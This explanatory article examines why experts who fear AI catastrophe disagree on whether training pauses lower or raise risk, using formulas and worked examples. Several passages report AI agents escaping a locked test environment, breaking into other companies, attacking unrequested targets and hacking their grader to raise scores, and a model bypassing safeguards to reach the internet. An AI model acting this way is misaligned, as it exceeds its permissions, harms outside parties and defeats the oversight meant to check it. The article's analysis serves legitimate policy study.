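# Expert disagreement over whether AI pauses lower or raise catastrophe risk

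## What an AI pause is and how the dispute arose

An AI pause is a temporary halt to training AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. A halt imposed by law or treaty, often with no fixed end date, is called a moratorium. People who want a pause usually fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, before anyone knows how to make it safe. Some people who share this fear don't want a pause, either because they think it would achieve little or because they expect it to raise the risk of catastrophe.

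### Training, computing power and risk

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model gains its basic abilities by learning to predict large amounts of text and other data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the longest and most expensive stage. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and operate software. A pause can cover all of this training or only part of it. A company that stops pretraining can still improve its existing models and run the small experiments that lead to better training methods.

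A rule that imposes a pause needs a quantity to limit, and computing power ("compute") is a common candidate. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A rule of thumb for ordinary language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, and an inspector can count the chips used. Capability is harder to determine in advance because developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it.

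Experts have not agreed on what measure a pause should use. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland explains that he disagrees with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who would rather block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

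A person's catastrophe probability is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction, or another outcome of stated severity, by a stated date. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on the game theory of a moratorium, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put median forecasts of total extinction at around 5%. They use 15% in their own model because they also count outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The 15% is their judgment after reading several surveys, not a survey result. Two people who give different probabilities may therefore differ only in which outcomes they count.

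The risk effect of a pause is the catastrophe probability with the pause minus the catastrophe probability without it, in percentage points. If someone believes that the risk is 15% without a pause and 12% with one, the risk effect is −3 points. Much of the public argument is instead about whether a pause is feasible. In their preprint, for example, Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing is safer, giving a state that pauses a safety level of 1, the maximum, and a state that races 0.85. They calculate only the conditions under which two rival states would find it in their interest to pause.

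### Four proposals that share a name

People use "pause" for at least four different proposals, and a person can, without contradiction, expect one of them to lower risk and another to raise it.

A company can halt its own training without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic did a version of this in late 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy) and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. UA.News reports that smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Outsiders have trouble checking such a halt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, fairly points out that Anthropic's own documents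 are the only evidence for both the original date and the delay.

A national halt would bind every developer in one country. Lifland's position comes close to this. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. How long a country could pause alone without losing first place depends on its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months.

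In an international halt, all the leading countries stop together. None of them falls behind by stopping as long as they all stop, so the difficulty is trusting each other and verifying that everyone has stopped. Under some of the conditions that Roussel and colleagues model, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears being the only one to pause.

The last proposal is a ban until developers meet stated conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023 and followed it in the autumn of 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement's signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. They would lift the prohibition only with strong public support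 and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. Such a ban has no end date and is permanent if nobody ever meets the conditions. It is narrower in one respect than a halt to frontier training, because it forbids only superintelligence and does not specify how much training developers may do short of that.

Another term, "pacing", has been widely used since the summer of 2026 and overlaps with all of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He says it does not mean halting model training or technical progress. He proposes, among other measures, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind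 and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes this waiting period as a pause, although the company could continue training throughout.

The length of a halt is also a poor guide to how much it delays AI progress. Lifland's group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait, if companies applied it to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Both estimates come from one group's forecasting model; the first is very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the second is slightly too low. Still, a halt that stops one activity while its substitutes continue will probably delay progress by less than the length of the halt.

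### From a private disagreement to a public one

Before the pause campaigns began, experts already disagreed about whether slowing AI would lower the risk. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reported on hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of his field. He said they had very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or a comparably irreversible disaster. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years before, perhaps partly because more people had become veterans and brought more views.

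This was one well-placed person's impression, and he did not publish a count of who held which view. His question was about the speed of progress in general, and a pause is only one way to change that. Still, his account shows that specialists were already divided before there was any prominent pause letter.

The first such letter came on 22 March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditing. The letter did not set a compute threshold or explain how to judge whether a system was "more powerful". It stated that the pause would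 not halt AI development in general. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and hundreds of leading researchers, according to Roussel and colleagues. People could sign it without having a view on pausing. Amodei, for one, has since written that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

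In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a debate on whether to push for a pause. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists contributions on the costs and benefits of pausing or slowing some kinds of AI progress, and on advocacy for doing so. Those who had agreed to take part included Holly Elmore, an advocate of a pause, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, Matthew Barnett of the forecasting organisation Epoch AI and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab. Ben West, who organised the series, hoped it would clarify which policies were on offer and why each might help or harm, though he did not expect it to produce agreement.

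For the next few years, until July 2026, calls for a pause came mainly from outside the AI companies. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

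A week later, employees of the leading AI companies released an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

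Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan: outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to a TimesLIVE round-up of reactions, Altman and Musk agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new regulation. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed calls for a pause, while an editorial in China's state-backed Global Times dismissed his essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

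OpenAI paused training again that month, this time of its most capable models, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he presented the decision as proactive and unconnected to any incident. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model in research to make later models more capable. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. By 2 December, David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, was calling Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the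 companies they govern.

Lifland replied to the second essay the next day, 1 December. He and Amodei both take the loss of control over advanced AI seriously and want development to slow down. Both support mandatory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and Lifland likes the waiting period but would make it longer. Yet Lifland wants a pause at once, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only some of these reasons concern the probability of catastrophe. A person could oppose a pause because it would delay cures and still expect it to reduce the risk, or could think it would increase the risk by handing the lead to someone less careful. Why do people who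 share a fear of AI catastrophe disagree about whether a pause would raise or lower its probability?

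## What it means for the sign of an effect to be uncertain

Let D stand for the risk effect of a pause, in percentage points:

D = P(catastrophe with the pause) − P(catastrophe without it)

D is negative if the pause lowers the risk and positive if the pause backfires by raising it. Both probabilities have to refer to the same outcome and the same date. A five-year halt starting in 2030 would lower the probability of human extinction by 2035 almost automatically, because most of the dangerous systems would arrive after that date, but it might not change the probability of extinction by 2100. D also includes only the change in risk that the pause causes. Governments are more likely to impose a pause when AI already looks dangerous, so a high risk in scenarios with a pause would not show that pausing raised it.

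A pause cannot remove more risk than there would be without one, so D cannot fall below the negative of that risk. Someone who puts that risk at 1% can think a pause would lower it by at most 1 percentage point, but they can think it would raise it by many more. People who consider uncontrolled superintelligence a silly worry are roughly in this position. They can oppose a pause solely for its other downsides, without claiming that it would raise the risk. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* sets their objections aside and considers only objections from people who accept that the danger is real.

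Doubt about the size of the risk is also different from doubt about the sign of D. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, part of a response to the July 2026 open letter from AI company employees, says it is unclear how much automated AI research would speed up progress or whether it would pose severe risks. Someone could share that doubt, be unsure whether the risk is 2% or 40%, and still be sure that a pause would reduce it.

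### Unsure, opposed or answering different questions

One person can be unsure of the sign of D because it depends on facts they don't know, such as whether rival countries would also stop, or how much safety researchers can achieve in a year. Each possible set of facts has its own D, and the person's distribution for D comes from how likely they think each set is. The single D they would report, based on their two overall probabilities, is the average of this distribution. The person has sign uncertainty if the distribution puts substantial probability on both sides of zero.

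*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with an economic model of a race between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. The race runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. One rule slows the leader by making its researchers use AI models that are some months old. If the danger from both countries ends when the first of them finishes, the rule raises the global catastrophe probability from 80% to 87%. If each country remains dangerous until it finishes, the rule lowers the probability from 99% to 97%. D is therefore +7 points on the first assumption and −2 on the second. These numbers describe an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of real risks. But someone who accepted the model and did not know which assumption was right would be unsure of the sign of D.

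In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" in 2020 to describe a problem in choosing grants. The foundation was often unsure whether reaching a goal would be good or bad for society, quite apart from whether anyone could reach it. This uncertainty can greatly reduce the value of working on the goal. Suppose success has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 2 units, a fifth of what it would be if success were certain to do good. Muehlhauser's question was broader than the sign of D because it covered all long-run effects on society.

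Two people can instead hold confident estimates of opposite sign, which is sign disagreement. One might believe that D lies between −10 and −2, and the other that it lies between +1 and +6. The lack of consensus that Muehlhauser reported in 2021 could have been sign disagreement, or it could have come from many people who were each unsure of the sign.

Some people also only appear to disagree, because they have different pauses in mind. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. According to the same essay, most signatories of the July letter want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, and want to avoid only a far more extreme acceleration. An opponent who hears "slow down" and a signatory who means "don't speed up that much" may give opposite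 answers without contradicting each other.

Even proposals from one source can have opposite effects. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways to slow the leading American companies, and Gan simulates a version of each while the rival country races. With no slowdown, the global catastrophe probability is 80%. If the danger ends when the first country finishes:

- A 12-month pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers lowers it to 71%.
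- Minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers lower it to 41%, at the best setting he tests.
- Making researchers use older models raises it to 87%, as above.
- A ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97%.

The older-model rule and the ceiling raise global risk because they delay the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the rival has time to catch up. But they reduce domestic risk, the risk from the leader's own AI, from 75% to 68% and 65% respectively. Two people could therefore cite the same simulation of the same rule and give opposite signs, if one meant domestic risk and the other global risk.

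Another common source of confusion is whether an author assumes that the pause works. Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual international halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they rate four scenarios for AI development, judging the risk of losing control of AI to be low under a coordinated global halt and high under today's light regulation. They list "difficult to implement" separately as a drawback of the halt. Their low rating therefore applies to a halt that the world has managed to coordinate, and it does not conflict with the view that a badly enforced halt would be dangerous.

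Survey respondents can notice this kind of ambiguity themselves. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on AI systems that might have experiences of their own, participants considered a moratorium on such systems until 2040. They were unsure what it would ban, whether it would require a broader AI pause, whether China would take part and whether it would end on time. Someone asked about a moratorium on frontier training would have to make assumptions about most of the same things.

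A short series of questions can tell these situations apart:

1. Give both people the same written proposal, and ask each for D. The proposal should specify who must stop doing what, when the pause starts and ends, how inspectors will check, and which outcome by which date counts as a catastrophe. If the opposite signs disappear, the two people had different pauses in mind.
2. Ask each person how likely it is that the true sign is the opposite of the one they gave. Someone who answers 5% has a firm view, and someone who answers 40% is unsure of the sign. Two firm views of opposite sign are a sign disagreement.
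3. Ask both to suppose that the pause turns out in a particular way, for instance that every leading country complies to the end. If they give the same D for every way it could turn out, they agree on how a pause affects risk and differ only on what would happen to this one.

The third question matters because the text of a proposal doesn't determine whether countries will obey it, so two people can read the same treaty and expect different pauses.

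### Two experts who agree on every mechanism

Here is an invented example. Two experts consider the same proposal for an international pause and see three ways it could turn out. All the leading countries might stop and stay stopped. The pause might leak, so that some developers carry on in secret or move abroad. Or it might collapse partway through, with everyone rushing to resume. The experts agree on D in each case. Their overall D is a weighted sum:

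D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃

Each weight w is the probability an expert gives to its outcome if the pause begins. The outcomes must not overlap, and the weights must add up to 1.

| How the pause turns out | D in that case (points) | Expert A's weight | Expert B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated and holds | −8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Leaks | +2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Collapses | +3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Overall D | | −0.8 | +1.3 |

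For Expert A, the sum is 0.3 × (−8) + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.8. For Expert B, it is 0.1 × (−8) + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = +1.3. If both put the risk without a pause at 20%, A expects a pause to lower it to 19.2% and B expects a pause to raise it to 21.3%.

A and B already agree about how AI might escape human control, so arguing about that would not bring their views closer together. Evidence about treaties, inspection and the incentive to cheat could. If the remaining probability is divided between leaking and collapsing in roughly the proportions either of them uses, D changes sign when the chance of the pause holding is about 22% or 23%. B might therefore support a pause that begins only after every leading country has accepted inspections, if that condition raised the chance of the pause holding above this level.

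Expert A thinks there is a 70% chance that the pause will leak or collapse, and so a 70% chance that it will raise the risk. Yet A's overall D is negative, because the reduction in the good case is so much larger than the increase in the others. A should therefore agree both that the pause will probably make things worse and that it lowers the overall probability of catastrophe. If a survey offered only "raises risk" and "lowers risk", A could choose either, depending on how A understood the question.

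The same formula works when the scenarios are facts that the pause cannot change, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. The risk without a pause then also differs between scenarios, so the subtraction has to be done within each scenario before averaging. For example, D for Gan's older-model rule is +7 on one assumption and −2 on the other. Someone who thought the two assumptions equally likely would get 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−2) = +2.5. Comparing the 87% from one assumption with the 99% from the other would give −12, which doesn't measure the rule's effect because the assumptions differ too.

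### No effect and effects that cancel

An estimate of D near zero can mean that a pause would do very little. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining could well be such a case, since Lifland's group expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

It can also mean that large effects cancel. Suppose one expert thinks that D is 0 whatever happens, and another thinks it is equally likely to be −10 or +10. Both report an overall D of 0. If they could find out in advance how the pause would turn out, the first would gain nothing, but the second would pause only in the good case and so reduce the risk by 5 points on average. Research on which pauses succeed is therefore very valuable to the second expert, and the subject can matter even when the average effect is near zero.

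Effects can cancel within a single scenario too. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works this out for one leading AI lab whose development takes 18 months at full speed. He measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If the lab afterwards resumes the path it was on, each month of a short pause reduces H by about

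mA − w

Here A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is roughly the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly hazard from existing AI systems. A month's pause therefore lowers the risk by about mA and raises it by w. When development begins, mA is about 0.119 and w is about 0.002, so pausing lowers the risk overall. By month 15.9, the existing systems are much more dangerous and less of the hazard lies ahead, so both terms are about 0.08 and the net effect is zero. Because the benefit and the harm are both still large at that point, a small change in how fast safety research progresses would determine whether pausing lowers or raises the risk.

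These figures are based on a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a judgment Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. He says nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, which determines m.

### Why lower risk does not settle the matter

Whether to support a pause depends on more than D, even if the estimate of D is firm and correct. A pause also delays whatever good AI would do, may create dangers that the definition of catastrophe leaves out, and takes money and political effort. People who agree about all these effects can still disagree about whether to pause, because they differ on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the other losses. Suppose two people agree that D is −1 point and that the delay would lose 3 units of value in medicine and economic growth. One counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, so a 1-point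 reduction is worth 1 unit, which is less than the delay would lose. The other gives great weight to future generations and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10,000 units, so the same reduction is worth 100 units, which is more than the delay would lose.

Gan also reports risk and value separately for his lab model and does not convert one into the other. In one policy he examines, the lab spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes development while still devoting all its spare computing power to safety. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in his main scenario, even though the 8% figure assumes somewhat less productive safety research. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of that value over the first two.

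Supporters of slowing down AI also care about its benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers", while proposing that the US and China cooperate on a temporary pause. He thinks people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* similarly states that the most likely outcomes from AI are positive, but that rapid development also carries risks. Someone who accepts both claims could support or oppose a particular pause.

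Other dangers may already be part of D, so counting them separately risks double counting. Barnett and Scher rate a coordinated halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but give it a middling rating for the danger that the world gets stuck with harmful values or a stable authoritarian regime. D already covers such a regime if it counts as a catastrophe. If only extinction counts, the regime is a separate consideration, and a pause could lower the risk of extinction while making tyranny more likely. Barnett and Scher give today's light regulation the same middling rating, so they don't claim that a halt would increase this danger. But *The Pacing of the Frontier*, though sympathetic to pacing, accepts that there are reasons to worry about giving any group the means to steer AI development.

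Someone can believe that D is below zero and still oppose a pause, because they may think the reduction in risk is too small to justify the delay, or object to the powers that enforcement would require. A government may also refuse to pause out of national interest. Even in the model that Roussel and colleagues use, where pausing is always safer, a moratorium is a state's best choice only when the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the other stakes.

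Someone can also support a pause while being unsure of the sign of its effect. Expert A in the invented example could do so, even though A thinks the pause would probably raise the risk. Others might have an overall D of about zero and support a pause for other reasons. Barnett and Scher list slower disruption to society among the advantages of a halt, and a person who fears mass unemployment could want that regardless of the effect on the probability of catastrophe.

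## Why a pause might lower risk

The usual case for a pause is that it buys time. The argument has four premises:

1. Present safety methods are inadequate for the AI systems that are coming.
2. With more time, people would improve those methods, or the institutions and defences around them.
3. A pause would deliver that time by postponing dangerous systems.
4. The improvement would outlast the pause.

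If all four premises are true, developers will be better prepared when they reach dangerous capabilities. A pause would then lower risk, unless it also created new dangers large enough to cancel the gain. Skeptics usually reject one of the premises, but they differ on which one.

### Whether present methods are inadequate

Supporters of slowing down cite the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents more than any other evidence. In his September essay, Amodei describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He argues that the damage was small only because the agents had limited abilities. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions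 of dollars in damage.

The incident shows that one leading company's methods failed to keep a current model within its task. The forecast about stronger models is an extrapolation that assumes abilities will grow faster than alignment improves. The cause of the failure also matters for this premise, although the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, calls it irrelevant whether such hacks come from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence. Companies could correct careless containment with existing methods, and that might take months. If training itself produces agents that will do almost anything for a higher score, the remedy requires research that nobody has finished.

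Anthropic, the company behind the essay, put the risk that its current models will go off the rails at "low" in its August risk report, up from "very low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. That is consistent with the premise, which is about later systems. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan from July 2026, makes the stronger claim that the industry has "no remotely adequate plan" for controlling superintelligence and expects to work one out as it goes. *AI 2040* does not expect humans to keep effective control if the race continues.

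Many critics reject the premise because they don't expect such systems soon, or at all. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses to *AI 2040*, Zvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like himself, who don't. Other critics think market pressure will solve alignment because companies want products that behave. Zvi disagrees with both groups but accepts that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose the plan, since such a person sees little risk for a pause to remove.

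In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, like a roll of dice, and says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls this a theory that operational excellence plus moderate caution is enough, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Zvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he and Amodei disagree about whether the same kind of effort will work on much more capable ones.

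### What the time could buy

Amodei's September essay contains the best-known recent statement of the second premise. He writes that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time to advance alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He gives no probability with or without the extra time, and doesn't say how bad an outcome would have to be to count as seriously wrong. He also assumes that developers get the extra time and use it well. His claim therefore supports the second premise but isn't an estimate of the effect of a pause, which he opposes.

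He is optimistic because researchers now have something useful to study. He compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but says current models are capable enough to deceive, cheat and act in groups. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time for more reliable operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model).

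Interpretability could matter because a model that behaves well during tests may do so for the wrong reasons. If researchers could read its goals or plans from its internal workings, they would depend less on its behaviour. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei bet strongly that the field would have a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (that is, by 2030 to 2035), but worried that AI might advance too quickly to allow that much time. In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody slowed down. A pause that added a year or two would then reach only the early part of Amodei's range, unless AI systems sped up the research.

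Testers also need methods that still work when a model tries to manipulate its own score, as the OpenAI agents did. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine the training process as well as the finished model, and these evaluators need time to learn how a company works before they can judge it. Better tests reduce risk if they reveal a danger and the company then holds the model back, even when nobody yet knows how to fix the fault.

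Security work protects what the other research achieves, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. Better protection against theft takes physical and organisational changes as well as new ideas, which is partly why Anthropic delayed its pretraining run.

Laws also take time, so Amodei wants voluntary standards in the meantime. A pause could improve the content of those laws. Lifland agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous training and releases, but he expects contested judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. If that science advanced during a pause, officials would have a better basis for deciding which models to block.

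An international agreement probably takes the longest to prepare. Under *AI 2040*'s Plan A, the United States and China locate the world's large concentrations of chips, audit data centres and publish AI research so that each can see what the other is doing.

Society could also use a pause to strengthen its defences. Amodei considers well-made AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. While frontier training is halted, defenders could keep using existing models to find and fix flaws in important software. Attackers could use existing models too, so this helps only if defenders make better use of the time.

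### How much time would be enough

People who agree that time helps may still disagree about how quickly it helps. Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI assistance. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A curve can express this disagreement by showing the probability of catastrophe for each amount of extra time before critical capabilities arrive. The figures below are invented and assume that the pause has no other effects.

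| View | No extra time | 2 extra years | 10 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research pays off quickly | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| Research pays off slowly | 40% | 35% | 12% |
| Present methods lead nowhere | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| There is little danger | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

A two-year delay lowers the risk estimates by 12, 5, 1 and 0.2 points. The person who fears catastrophe most expects almost as little benefit from this delay as the person who fears it least, so a high estimate of catastrophe risk is weak evidence that someone expects a short pause to help. With a ten-year delay, the largest reduction is 28 points, for the person who thinks research produces results slowly.

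No experiment has measured this curve, the chance of successful alignment as a function of the time available. Evidence from current models can show whether a technique works on them, but the curve also depends on whether the technique will work on systems far more capable than any that exist. Supporters of Plan A have said that the curve is what matters and that they are trying to survey researchers about it.

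### The objection that calendar time is not safety progress

A year in which nobody trains a frontier model would not necessarily produce useful safety research. Companies could spend it preparing the next training run or improving their products. Legislators could lose interest once the immediate danger seemed to have passed. Safety researchers might also need more capable models to make progress, in which case a pause could weaken their work.

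Amodei anticipates part of this objection when he says that developers must use the time wisely and that pacing must not become "an empty exercise". The usual remedy is to attach conditions to the pause, such as reserving computing power for safety research, paying for outside evaluators, or making resumption depend on specified results. In Gan's illustrative simulations, guaranteeing shares of computing power for safety research and customers reduced global risk far more than a 12-month pause did.

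Some safety work needs time that extra money can't replace. Hiring fifty times as many negotiators wouldn't produce a treaty in a week, and engineers need time to build secure facilities. Outside groups also have to repeat an important experiment before anyone should rely on it. These tasks would continue at roughly their usual speed while AI research accelerated, so a pause would give people more time to finish them.

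Another reply is that a pause can help even if safety research doesn't speed up. Suppose safety researchers produce ten useful results a year, and developers will reach a dangerous capability in one year without a pause or three years with one. The researchers would have ten results by then without a pause and thirty with one. This assumes that their output stays constant during the pause, but it could fall if the work depends on access to better models. It also assumes that the additional results help with the later system. If researchers keep refining a method that can't work on superintelligence, thirty results may be no better than ten.

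The objection shows that a pause's length is a bad measure of its benefit, but it doesn't show that a pause has no benefit. The objection is also much weaker against a pause that comes with money, access to models and conditions for resuming than against one that only forbids training until a fixed date.

### Whether a pause would deliver the time

The third premise fails if a halt stops one activity while the rest of AI research continues. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is one such limited measure. Lifland's group estimates that, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The group expects even the 60-to-90-day wait to delay white-collar automation by only about 3.5 to 5 months, well short of the year or two that Amodei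 says could greatly reduce risk.

Stopping all AI research and development would postpone dangerous systems by closer to the full length of the halt, because there would be fewer substitutes for the halted work. But it would be harder to enforce, and a company that did it alone might soon lose its lead. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, reports an informal poll that Kokotajlo took at a talk to about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked for a show of hands on how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead, which leaves roughly one month for safety. The audience was not a representative sample, and people can copy their neighbours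 in a show of hands. But the answers fit the expectation in *AI 2040* that the winner of the race won't slow down by itself.

Critics who deny this premise often mean that governments will never agree to a pause. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Alberto concludes that one probably won't happen. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the cooperation in Plan A to a fairy tale. When people say that America or China would never do it, Zvi tells them to find an alternative. That is a fair demand of anyone who accepts the danger, but it doesn't make an agreement more likely.

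Refusal to begin a pause is a reason to doubt that one is feasible, but it doesn't change how a pause would affect risk. Leaks after a pause begins, however, could weaken or reverse that effect.

### Whether the gain would last

The fourth premise matters because a pause could delay the danger without reducing it. This would happen if developers learned nothing during the pause and then built the same systems in the same way.

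Some gains from a pause would be hard to lose. Published research remains available, secure data centres remain in use, and inspectors keep their experience. Other gains are less durable. A later government can repeal a law or leave a treaty, companies may relax their standards once they are competing again, and alignment methods that work on the models studied during the pause may fail on the next generation.

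How a pause ends also affects this premise. If unused chips and better algorithms have accumulated, developers might resume with a sudden jump in capability that their new safety methods can't handle. Several readers of *AI 2040* raised a version of this worry. Zvi reports that *AI 2040* answers it partly with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries could destroy each other's AI computing power if the deal broke down. The threat is meant to deter a sudden race, though it could create new dangers.

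### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepts the first premise in its strongest form but doubts that a short pause would help much. Its president, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He expects superintelligence built with anything like present techniques to kill everyone. If he is right, developers could not learn from their first serious failure, because nobody would survive it.

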